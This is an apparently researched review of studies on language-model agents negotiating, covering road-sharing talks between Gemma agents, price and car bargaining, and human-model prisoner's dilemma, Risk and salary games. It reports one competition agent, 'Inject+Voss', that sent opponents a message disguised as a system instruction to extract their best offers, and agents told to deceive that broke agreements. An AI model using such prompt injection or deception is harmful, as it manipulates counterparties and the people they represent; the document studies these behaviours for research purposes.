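Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google model small enough for the team to run on a laptop. One represented driverless cars and the other cars with human drivers. In each round, each agent claimed a share of the road between 0 and 1. If the claims added up to 1 or less, the talks ended and each side got what it had claimed. Otherwise the agents went to another round, with a maximum of five rounds. Even equal claims could fail, since two claims of 0.55 add up to 1.10.

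Each round after the first reduced the value of what an agent eventually received by 10%. After five rounds without agreement, the program divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic.

An agent's private target could differ from its public claim. In one negotiation, the driverless agent aimed for 0.65 but claimed 0.70. The prompt encouraged such gaps by instructing agents to decide strategically what to reveal.

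The team told aggressive agents to get as much road as possible for their own side, even at the other's expense, and fair agents to find a division that was fair to both. It tested four pairings of these objectives with each of 45 traffic mixes, running each combination three times with a briefing on traffic safety and three times without. Of the 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down. The rounds below are all from negotiations with the briefing. They come from *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), a companion paper on what appear to be the same negotiations.

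| Objectives | Agreements | Breakdowns | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 83 | 187 | 3.77 |
| Only the human-driver agent fair | 169 | 101 | 2.82 |
| Only the driverless agent fair | 229 | 41 | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 269 | 1 | 1.10 |

Pairs of fair agents failed to reach agreement once in 270 attempts, while pairs of aggressive agents failed more than two-thirds of the time. But with the briefing, 36 of the 134 agreements between fair agents left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed.

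### Coding the replies

Labelling an agent's action as a raise, a hold or a cut takes only arithmetic. For attitude, the team had Gemma 3 12B choose a single label for each message:

| Attitude | What the message does |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Accepts that the other side has a valid point or need |
| Evidence | Justifies the agent's own claim with facts or reasoning |
| Ignore | Passes over the other side's point |
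| Dismiss | Calls the other side's position wrong or unreasonable |
| Push | Presses the other side to change its position |
| Threat | Warns that the agent will make things worse for the other side unless it gives way |

If a message fits several labels, threat takes priority over push, and push over dismiss. A polite phrase before a disagreement does not count as acknowledgement.

Zhou and colleagues used these labels to define two patterns. In "constructive reciprocity", one agent offers evidence or an acknowledgement and the other acknowledges it in reply. In "conflict escalation", one agent pushes or dismisses and the other replies by raising its claim. A negotiation counts as containing a pattern if the pattern occurs at least once.

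| | Agreements (750) | Breakdowns (330) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive reciprocity | 371 (49.5%) | 65 (19.7%) |
| Conflict escalation | 20 (2.7%) | 330 (100%) |

The second row looks even more impressive when read in the other direction. Of the 350 negotiations with conflict escalation, 330 (94%) broke down, while none of the 730 without it did.

The team describes these results as associations rather than causal effects. It chose the two patterns after seeing the agents' replies in these negotiations, so the patterns still need testing on new negotiations.

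### Why escalation appeared in every breakdown

Conflict escalation is impossible in the first round, and by the published totals, at most 79 of the 750 agreements can have gone past it. The agents took 4,958 turns in all. The 330 breakdowns lasted ten turns each, or 3,300 turns, which leaves 1,658 turns, or 829 rounds, for the agreements. Every agreement needs at least one round, so only 79 of those rounds can have been later ones.

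So at least 671 of the 730 negotiations without escalation ended before escalation was possible. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* covers a closely related error in epidemiology, called immortal time bias. Patients must live long enough to receive a late treatment, which can make the treatment appear to prolong life.

Among the negotiations that continued, those that broke down also had more chances for escalation. They contained 2,640 replies in which an agent could have raised its claim, compared with 158 in those that reached agreement. If each negotiation with any escalation had escalated exactly once, the rate per reply would have been 12.5% in breakdowns and 12.7% in agreements. The true rates are probably higher, but the counts alone don't show that agents escalated more often per reply in the talks that failed.

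After a push, agents raised their claims 67% of the time in negotiations that broke down and 42% of the time in those that ended in agreement. They lowered them 24% and 52% of the time, respectively. But the settlement rule produces some of this difference, because sorting negotiations by outcome partly sorts them by whether claims went up or down. Talks reach a second round only if the claims add up to more than 1, and can then settle only if the total falls. If they settle in round two, at least one of the two revisions must therefore be downward.

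The agents' instructions may also account for some of the pattern. Comparing only negotiations with the same objectives would help, but the traffic mix would still matter, because it seems to have made some negotiations much harder from the start. Among aggressive agents with the briefing, one of 15 negotiations with equal densities reached agreement, compared with 42 of 120 with unequal densities. All three runs with densities of 0.3 and 0.3 failed, while all three with 0.2 and 0.3 settled in round one.

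### Acknowledgements and agreement

The objection about length is weaker for the result on constructive reciprocity, because the agreements had fewer replies in which the pattern could appear (908, compared with 2,970 in the breakdowns). At least 371 of the replies in the agreements (41%) fit the pattern. Even if every reply in the 65 breakdowns where the pattern appeared had fit it, the rate across all breakdowns would have been only 20%.

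It is harder to say that acknowledgements helped bring about the agreements. In most agreements, the only reply contained both the acknowledgement and the claim that settled the matter. The first agent had no further turn, so the acknowledgement can't have changed what it did.

The agents also did not reliably return acknowledgements. In talks that ended in agreement, they replied with an acknowledgement 40% of the time after an acknowledgement and 52% of the time after evidence. In talks that broke down, they pushed in reply to 49% of acknowledgements and 42% of pushes. Pushing was therefore common in failed talks, but agents were no more likely to push after a push than after an acknowledgement.

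These comparisons depend on labels from the same model that wrote the messages. If Gemma tends to misread a certain phrase, it may also tend to write it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) finds that a model's labels can lead researchers to wrong conclusions even when the labelling is accurate or the prompting is careful. This is a bigger problem for constructive reciprocity, which is measured entirely by such labels, than for conflict escalation, where the raised claim is calculated arithmetically.

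### A deadlock and a recovery

One breakdown in negotiations between aggressive agents doesn't look much like an escalating spiral. The density was 0.7 for driverless cars and 0.2 for human drivers, and the human-driver agent moved second in each round.

| Round | Driverless claim | Human-driver claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
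| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The driverless agent conceded 0.05 each time, and the human-driver agent raised its own claim by the same amount instead of conceding in return. In a private note, the human-driver agent called one of these concessions "a stalling tactic". Raising its claim was also poor play. In the last round, it could have settled by claiming the remaining 0.35, but it claimed 0.50 and got 0.22 by default. According to its private note, it expected the 0.50 claim to avoid the default division, but that claim guaranteed it. The driverless agent received 0.78 by default, more than its final claim of 0.65.

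Some of what the coding scheme counts as conflict may therefore be a small model failing to apply the settlement rule. Stronger models might do better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), where agents bargain over supply contracts, the flagship models reached agreement every time and the weakest group 96.8% of the time. That is a different game, with a rule for accepting offers, so we can't infer from these results how often those models would deadlock over a road.

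Other negotiations recovered even though the language stayed harsh. In one between fair agents, the claims added up to 1.10, then 1.05, then 1.00. In the final round, the human-driver agent called its opponent's claim "far beyond what is reasonable" while lowering its own from 0.375 to 0.35. The driverless agent then lowered its claim from 0.675 to 0.65, which produced an agreement. Across the negotiations that ended in agreement, agents answered 43% of pushes with another push, even though they lowered their claims after 52% of pushes. In another recovery, the tone softened too. After a dismissal in round one, both agents switched to acknowledgements and made small concessions.

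Harsh language can also win concessions without leading to a deal. In Luca and colleagues' price talks, sellers lowered their prices faster for angry buyers than for happy ones, but the angry buyers still rejected nearly every offer.

### Private notes and public messages

The agents' private notes often showed a different attitude from the messages they sent their opponent. Zhou and colleagues found that the two had the same label in only 44.5% of turns. When a note was labeled as evidence, the message usually was too (82%), but notes labeled as dismissals were paired with pushes (40%) more often than with dismissals (35%).

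Much of this mismatch is between different kinds of hostility. If dismiss, push and threat are grouped as confrontational and the remaining labels are grouped together, the published percentages imply that private and public attitudes matched in about 80% of turns or more. The coding rules also create some of the mismatch. A private note counts as a push only if it states an intention to make the opponent change, so an agent that privately calls a claim unreasonable and then asks its opponent to lower it is coded as moving from "dismiss" to "push" without any obvious change of stance.

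Agents sometimes took a harder line in private than in public. At least 302 public messages that justified a claim with evidence came with a private note that pushed or dismissed. Some agents dismissed their opponent in private but acknowledged it in public, and wrote in their notes that they wanted to "show flexibility". In 39.5% of these turns, the public claim was also lower than the private target, so the agent had softened its demand as well as its tone. In the other common shifts, agents usually changed their wording but kept the same number.

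A friendly public reply may be a planned tactic or a response to the other side's friendliness, and the private notes can't establish which. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a private plan, make a non-binding public announcement and then act. In the settings where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written the intention to do so in their private plans in more than 90% of cases. The researchers still treat the plans as self-reports, since a model generates them like any other text and they may not reflect how it reached its decision. In the road game, there is less to check the notes against, because the public claim is itself the action that determines the settlement.

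### What a causal test would need

For escalation to cause breakdowns, a push or dismissal must make the other agent more likely to raise its claim, and that raise must reduce the chance of agreement by more than the increase in the total claimed would on its own.

Researchers could test whether tone affects a model's reply by having it answer a polite claim of 0.70 in one copy of a negotiation and a dismissive claim of 0.70 in another. Changing the number while keeping the wording would then show whether agents react more to claims than to tone. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a scripted opponent suited to this, because its tone never alters its price. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes similar edits to conversations between people and chatbots. Rewriting one message shifted the model's next reply in the predicted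 direction, but how often the model already gave that kind of reply limited the shift.

The second test has to remove the arithmetic effect of a larger claim. Researchers could force one agent to raise its claim in round two, return it to its former level in round three, and let the opponent respond freely. If the opponent's later claims were higher than in an unaltered copy of the negotiation, the raise would have had an effect that outlasted the extra demand. If they were the same, there would be no sign of a spiral, even though the forced raise had delayed agreement by a round.

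Liang and Xu have already tried a blunter intervention, removing the messages from their supply negotiations so that agents exchanged only numerical offers. Agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, so the messages seem to have helped on balance. But nearly all of those negotiations succeeded either way, so there was little conflict for messages to make worse. The road game, where almost a third of the talks failed, would be a better test of removing them.

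## Whether agents return each other's concessions in price bargaining

In the road negotiations, an agent could raise its claim from one round to the next. People haggling over a price rarely do that; a seller who has asked for $350 doesn't usually ask for $380 next. Each side can therefore mainly return or withhold concessions, which are steps towards the other side's price.

### A haggle with and without matching

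Suppose the owner of a used bicycle will accept $180 or more and a buyer will pay at most $300. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiation researchers call this range the *zone of possible agreement*. Neither party knows the other's limit. The seller opens at $380 and the buyer at $140. Researchers call such opening offers *anchors* because the final price tends to stay close to them.

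The seller then cuts her price by $30 a round. One buyer matches each cut, and another raises his offer by only $10.

| Round | Seller asks | Matching buyer offers | Stingy buyer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $380 | $140 | $140 |
| 2 | $350 | $170 | $150 |
| 3 | $320 | $200 | $160 |
| 4 | $290 | $230 | $170 |
| 5 | $260 | $260 (deal) | $180 |
| 6 | $230 | | $190 |
| 7 | $200 | | $200 (deal) |

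Not matching saves the second buyer $60. The seller could have prevented this by matching too. If she had cut her price by only $10 whenever he raised his offer by $10, they would have met at $260. But that would have taken twelve steps each, and one of them might have given up first.

When both sides match each other's concessions, the price ends up halfway between their opening offers. If the seller had opened at $440, matching would have led to a price of $290. Changing either opening offer therefore changes the price by half as much.

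A party's offers, plotted against the round number, form its *concession curve*. Both buyers here have straight curves. A curve alone doesn't show reciprocity, because the first buyer might have raised its offer by $30 a round whatever the seller did. Scripting the seller's cuts would show whether the buyer responds to them, but research on language models mostly relies on less direct evidence.

### Knowing what the other side wants

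When a purchase has several terms, a party can repay a concession on one term with a concession on another. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by having two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The parties had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty, and random weights set how much each term was worth to each party. In some negotiations, one or both parties received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

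The team ran 100 negotiations under each condition. A party scores 0 for a deal worth the same to it as walking away, and 1 for its ideal contract.

| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer gained when only the seller had the list of what the buyer wanted, even though a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should be able to charge for it. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, while the seller's loss is less than twice its own, so the list clearly failed to help sellers but may not have hurt them.

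The informed buyers absorbed the list of the seller's priorities in their prompts. By the middle of a negotiation, more than about 70% of the priorities they attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is better evidence that these models can infer what the other side wants, because those agents hadn't been given the answers.

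The clearest sign of unreturned concessions is in the final contracts. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave way did not get a much higher price in return. On average, the prices in those deals were within $1,000 of the prices in deals where the buyer gave way.

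Cosentino and colleagues also checked whether agents that moved towards something they believed the other side wanted also moved towards their own top priorities in the same offer. On average they didn't, and when only one side had the list, that side tended to get less for its concessions. However, this measure only detects trades within a single offer. If a seller conceded the interior and the buyer replied by raising its price offer, the seller would still count as having conceded for nothing, although people ordinarily return concessions this way.

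In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either agent proposed and barely depended on how much the parties cared about price. The team takes this as evidence that the agents adjust locally from an anchor instead of planning trades. That may well be true, but the final price would also follow the first offer if two agents matched each other's steps perfectly, as the bicycle example shows. The flat prices after other concessions are stronger evidence against reciprocity.

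Making agents spell out a trade should help if they fail to trade because they don't think of it, but it did not make their deals more efficient. Before each offer, the team had both agents name a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the average distance from the nearest contract that neither side could improve without hurting the other was 0.053 without the instruction and 0.058 with it. In one example, the buyer and the seller each proposed a sensible swap, but the two swaps interfered with each other.

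The share of informed negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to 20% with the instruction. This may be chance, although Cosentino and colleagues treat it as a substantial drawback. The failure rate in their plain condition, which had no list and no trade plan, differed by a similar amount between their two experiments, at 13% in one and 5% in the other.

### When people and models concede

People often hold their price for a while and then make a large concession. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared this timing with that of models, using a house sale that human volunteers had negotiated in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of the sale 100 times.

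The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each party's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The party's offers move by 2*b* in total, *d* is the middle of that range, *a* sets how quickly the party moves, and *c* sets when. The two sharpest bends in the curve are 1.32/|*a*| turns apart, and about 58% of the total movement happens between them. Shah and colleagues define rigidity as the share of the negotiation outside that fast stretch:

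rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × number of turns)

In a six-turn negotiation, a party with an *a* of 1 has a fast stretch of 1.32 turns and a rigidity of 0.78. With an *a* of 0.25, the fast stretch takes up most of the negotiation, and rigidity drops to 0.12. A second measure, burstiness, rescales *a* and *b* and multiplies them, so it also reflects the size of the concessions.

| | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
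|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People split the available $10,000 evenly and made most of their concessions in about two of their 5.6 turns. The models conceded more steadily as buyers, and two of them had a median settlement price that gave the buyer the entire $10,000.

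The rigidity index measures when a party concedes, not how much, so its name is misleading. A buyer that raises its offer by $100 a turn gets the same low score as one that raises it by $2,000 a turn. GPT-4.1 mini's buyer had a rigidity of almost zero, which Shah and colleagues suggest means it complied too readily. But it seems to have been a tough buyer that raised its offers slowly, since its burstiness was the lowest in the group (0.18, compared with 0.39 for human buyers) and it usually bought the house at the seller's minimum. The scores are rough, because each curve has four adjustable numbers and the negotiations lasted only five or six turns.

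The models' anchors also differed from people's. Model buyers centred their offers on $225,000, while human buyers and sellers both centred theirs near $230,000. These figures are values of *d*, the middle of the fitted curve, so the actual opening offers would have been further apart.

Sellers played by three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early in the conversation, although their instructions forbade it. A buyer that knows the seller's minimum has little reason to offer more, even if it tends to return concessions, so the low prices don't necessarily mean that the sellers were generous.

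Otherwise, limiting the parties to exchanging numbers changed no model's median price by more than $500. Bargaining power also had little effect. Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of the sale in which one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative and more or less time pressure. GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six when the prompt included details about the house. Across the six versions, GPT-4.1 mini's median was between $230,000 and $233,800 with those details and always $225,000 without them. Including the details therefore changed its median price more than varying the bargaining power did.

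Because the team fitted the buyer's and seller's curves separately, the results don't show whether either party's concessions depended on the other's. The agents' insensitivity to bargaining power gives some reason to doubt that they did, since an agent that ignores its own strong position may also ignore how much the other side has just conceded.

### Warm and dominant agents

In those two experiments, the researchers wrote all the agents' instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) instead held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote the instructions. The design follows the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

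The competition produced 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, the agents haggled over the price of a table. In the final round, they negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, so the parties could gain by trading one issue for another. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise. Before submitting their final prompts, participants could practise on a sale and a rental negotiation, but the organisers warned them not to tailor their prompts to the details of either.

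GPT-4.5 scored each agent's prompt from 0 to 100 separately for warmth (being friendly, being sympathetic and trying to understand the other side) and dominance (assertively and forcefully pursuing one's own interests). An agent can score high on both.

When failed negotiations are counted, warmer agents did better on nearly every measure, including their own gains, joint value, and their counterparts' satisfaction. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents earned more. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warmth helped agents reach more deals, not get better terms.

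Suppose, for example, that one agent closes 90% of its negotiations and averages 50 points per deal, while a harsher agent closes only 60% but averages 65. The first agent earns an average of 45 points per negotiation, and the harsher one earns 39.

One of the harshest entrants, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *PNAS*. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. It had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

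Whether dominance causes impasses in general is less clear. Vaccaro and colleagues write that it raises the risk of an impasse, and that dominant agents had longer conversations, which tended to fail. But they also report that dominance had no significant effect on any outcome except the value an agent claimed for itself. The comparison also wasn't randomised. People who wrote warm prompts may also have told their agents to compromise or to avoid ending without a deal, and those instructions would produce more agreements even if the friendly wording had no effect on opponents.

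The transcripts offer some evidence that wording affects whether agents reach a deal. Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and both were associated with reaching a deal. But people also thank each other more when a negotiation is going well, so the gratitude may not have helped produce the deals. The published analysis also compares whole negotiations, so it doesn't show whether opponents responded to a warm message with warmth or with a concession.

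Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to best and final and promising that it wouldn't see the answers. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent applied mild pressure by asking, "How am I supposed to do that?" It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition. Like the sellers who revealed their minimum in the house sale, its opponents did badly at least partly because they disclosed how far they would go, and an observer looking only at the final prices could mistake that for soft bargaining.

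All the agents in the competition ran on the same model, so the results may not carry over to other models. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books on an open market, and the company then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Separating tone from price

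When a language model plays an aggressive negotiator, its wording and its offers usually change together. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues found in 2024 that an agent pretending to be desperate could improve its payoff by 20% against GPT-4. The gain may have come from GPT-4 responding to the agent's claims of desperation, but an agent told to act desperate may also make different offers.

TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' test with a scripted opponent, avoids this problem. At the start of each negotiation, a program draws the opponent's hidden traits: its limit price, its urgency and its stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. On each turn, a fixed rule uses these traits and the negotiation's history to produce a decision, a price, and cues for the message's sentiment and bargaining posture. The cues affect only the wording, so if the rule lowers the opponent's price from $300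 to $290, the offer is $290 whether the message is warm or menacing.

Not every reaction to tone is reciprocity. In some of the negotiations, the opponent's wording reflects its true stance, so an aggressive message signals that it will hold out for longer. An agent that concedes after such a message may be making good use of that information. Zhang and colleagues therefore built six kinds of opponent. Four combine wording that does or doesn't reveal the opponent's stance with prices that depend more or less on the agent's recent behaviour. The other two are stress tests, one with noisy prices and one that bargains hard and uses pressuring language.

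Varying how much the opponent's prices depend on the agent's behaviour also helps researchers study concessions. A concession can gain something in return from an opponent that reacts to it, but is mostly wasted on one that follows its own schedule. A good negotiator would learn which kind of opponent it was facing and concede accordingly.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in the same 1,800 negotiations. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals, but differed in how much of the surplus they won and in how they used the tone cues. The rules don't let an agent go back on an offer, so an agent that gets tougher in response to a hostile tone can show it only by withholding further concessions. This also makes a spiral of rising demands impossible.

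### Do models give in too easily to start a spiral?

Price negotiations between models are unlikely to turn hostile if the models concede to almost anyone. Some agents do give in far too easily. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, even though its user hoped to spend $500. In the same research, weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than sellers facing an agent of equal ability.

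When copies of one model play both sides, a lopsided result can't mean that the model is soft in general. GPT-4.1 mini sold the house at the minimum price to another copy of itself that held out for that price. In the car negotiations, Qwen moved towards what the other side wanted when it was selling and away from it when it was buying. Perhaps the models learned these roles from text in which sellers try to please customers. Buyers don't always do better, though. In the six versions of the house sale with different bargaining power, GPT-4.1 nano's median price was at or just below the buyer's maximum of $235,000 whenever the prompt described the house.

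Newer models also seem to be better bargainers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that more capable models realise more of the available surplus in supply contracts. Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small ones from 2024 and 2025. In *PieArena* (2026), a Yale benchmark built from cases used in MBA courses, several models matched or beat top business-school students. Yale has since analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why, but its announcement identified neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

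*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) examines models as buyers in more detail by having them run a simulated business for a year. On a scale where 1 means buying at the supplier's cost, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6, the weakest of the 18 models, scored 0.596. No model bought at cost, but even Kimi won more than half of the bargaining range.

These buyers could also buy from other suppliers. The most stubborn of the six types of honest supplier made up 11% of the honest suppliers on the list but received only 4.8% of the money the models spent with honest suppliers. Each of the other five types received at least 14%. The most stubborn suppliers lost sales, though the models may have been avoiding high prices rather than reacting to the stubbornness itself.

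Walking out on "The Art of the Deal" had a similar effect. An agent that leaves refuses to reward hostility and ends the exchange before the hostility can grow. Refusing to give in during price bargaining therefore doesn't have to lead to escalation, so long as the agent can easily leave. The buyer in the jersey dispute couldn't leave as easily, because the seller already had her money.

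## People negotiating with language models

When a person negotiates with a model, either one may respond in kind to the other without the other doing the same. Researchers need to measure the two responses separately, because even a person who retaliates strongly won't get into an escalating conflict with a model that barely reacts.

Only experiments in which people negotiate with models can measure reciprocity or escalation between them. Many studies instead have people and models play the same game in separate groups, which shows how their styles differ but not how they react to each other.

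### A repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2

The most direct evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with simpler choices than a negotiation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven of these games. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned none. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after any round, so the expected length was five rounds.

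With these payoffs, the prospect of retaliation is reason enough to cooperate. Suppose a partner plays *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. Against this partner, a player who always cooperates earns 150 points on average, while one who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

Three groups played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it. The fourth played against other people.

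| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 69% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of nearly every game, with or without a chat, so the chat must have worked mainly by changing what people did. Their cooperation rose from 49% of rounds to 84% after a single conversation.

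The model responded to defection by defecting. Of the six strategies that Anwar and Georgalos considered, tit-for-tat best matched the model's moves in all three groups. The model rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Once a person had defected, the model kept punishing for longer than people did.

It is harder to tell whether people reciprocated with the model. Anwar and Georgalos estimated the mix of strategies that best explained people's moves, allowing for occasional mistakes. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat accounted for 40% of people facing another person and none of those facing GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation accounted for 15% of the first group and 40% of the second. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with other people but to cooperate unconditionally with the model.

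A tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator make the same moves until their partner defects. GPT-5.2 seldom defected unprovoked, so people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that so much cooperation makes the two strategies hard to tell apart. Pairing people with a model that defected at random or on a schedule would show which strategy they were using.

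The location also differed between conditions. The two groups that chatted with the model played in Lancaster, and the other two played in Birmingham. A change of city is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump in cooperation, but it could explain a larger share of the roughly 8-point difference in people's own cooperation with human and model partners.

People's messages don't reliably predict whether they will retaliate. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when they threatened to punish a partner who then defected, they followed through only about half the time.

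### What changes when people know it is a machine

Earlier research found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, an effect known as the "machine penalty". Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty among people who could chat. They had no group of people who played each other without chatting, so they can't tell whether chatting removed the penalty or whether it was absent from the start.

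In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied only what they told people about their opponent. Thirty people each played 50 rounds against an opponent described as a person, 50 against one described as a rule-based program and 50 against one described as a language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the opponent's moves in every round, and the players could not chat. People cooperated in 54% of rounds when told the opponent was a person and in about 48% when told it was either kind of machine.

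Afterwards, 26 of the 30 participants said they had rewarded or punished the language model more often than the rule-based program. So most of them believed they were responding to the language model's behavior, even though both opponents were the same model.

Jiang and colleagues also report that people restored trust more readily with a supposed human, but the measure behind this is ambiguous. It counts the opponent's cooperative moves between one spell of mutual cooperation and the next, relative to the length of the gap. The score was 0.44 for the supposed human and 0.36 for the declared language model. A higher score could mean that people tolerated more from a supposed human, or that they left more of that opponent's offers to cooperate unanswered. None of the study's measures compares people's replies to defection with their replies to cooperation, so they can't show reciprocity.

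### A conquest game and a job offer

Players have more to bargain over in the simplified version of the board game *Risk* that O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for *Cooperate to Compete*. Four players, each with a secret objective, fight over 12 territories. Once a turn, a player can open a private chat with an opponent and make a non-binding deal, such as a truce or a promise of troops.

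Forty people played 82 games. In each game, one person played against three models, drawn from a set of six made by Google, OpenAI and xAI. The team then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the person's place. In the table, "average agent" covers all six models.

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
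| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

People bargained harder than the models, as shown most clearly by how rarely they promised troops. The difference in counteroffers between people and the average agent narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable partners, but the difference is significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's introduction gives people's deal rate as 73.5% rather than 83.5%, but both figures are well below the agents' 94%.

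Gemini gave away much more than people did but won as often, so generous players could still win. But agents won more often when told to propose deals that favoured themselves (31% of games instead of 22%), and they still closed 95% of their negotiations. Agents told to deceive when necessary broke more agreements and won 33%. The opposing models evidently didn't retaliate enough to cancel out the gains from either approach. Some may not have noticed they were betrayed, because players see only the territories they hold or border.

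These totals don't show whether a broken promise made the victim more likely to break one in return. The game records should show this, but the team will release only the games between models, to protect the participants' privacy.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, varied the agent instead. In two of their five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with a model acting as the hiring manager. In one, the manager lost a point for every point the candidate gained. In the other, the candidate cared less about the date, so the two could trade. Moving the start from June to August took 800 points from the candidate and gave the manager 2,400, while a $5,000 rise in salary gave the candidate 1,500 points and took 1,500 from the manager. Making both changes left the candidate 700 points better off and the manager 900.

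The team ran 2,000 simulations across the five scenarios with GPT-4o playing both the person and the agent, then repeated them with 290 real people playing the person. The agent normally scored high on five traits: warmth, expertise, adaptability, skill at reading the other person, and transparency, meaning that people sometimes saw its private reasoning. The team lowered one trait at a time.

In the simulated hiring talks, the candidate's personality influenced the results most, while the agent's traits mattered little. With real candidates, the agent's transparency mattered most. Transparency was associated with fewer points in the version without room for trades and more points in the version with it. In both versions, people who saw the agent's reasoning felt they had achieved less and rated the agent as less truthful, perhaps because they disliked reading how it planned to keep their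 salary down.

Warmth didn't reliably win people over either. In another scenario, the agent had a professional interest to conceal, and people rated a warm agent as less truthful. But a model that scored the same conversations rated the warm agent more favourably.

These results are tentative. Each hiring scenario had 58 real participants across five settings, or about 12 per setting, and the analysis estimated effects without testing their significance. Of the 116 real candidates, 107 scored high on agreeableness, which left almost no disagreeable people to compare them with. The weak effect of real people's personalities may therefore be due more to who signed up than to personality mattering little. The study also didn't measure whether people returned individual concessions or hostile remarks.

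### Bargaining styles in separate groups

If models concede more than people do, the difference may not show when models bargain only with each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everybody, while each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, swapping it for a green chip gains the first $0.30 and the second $0.40. Players could make and answer offers but not talk.

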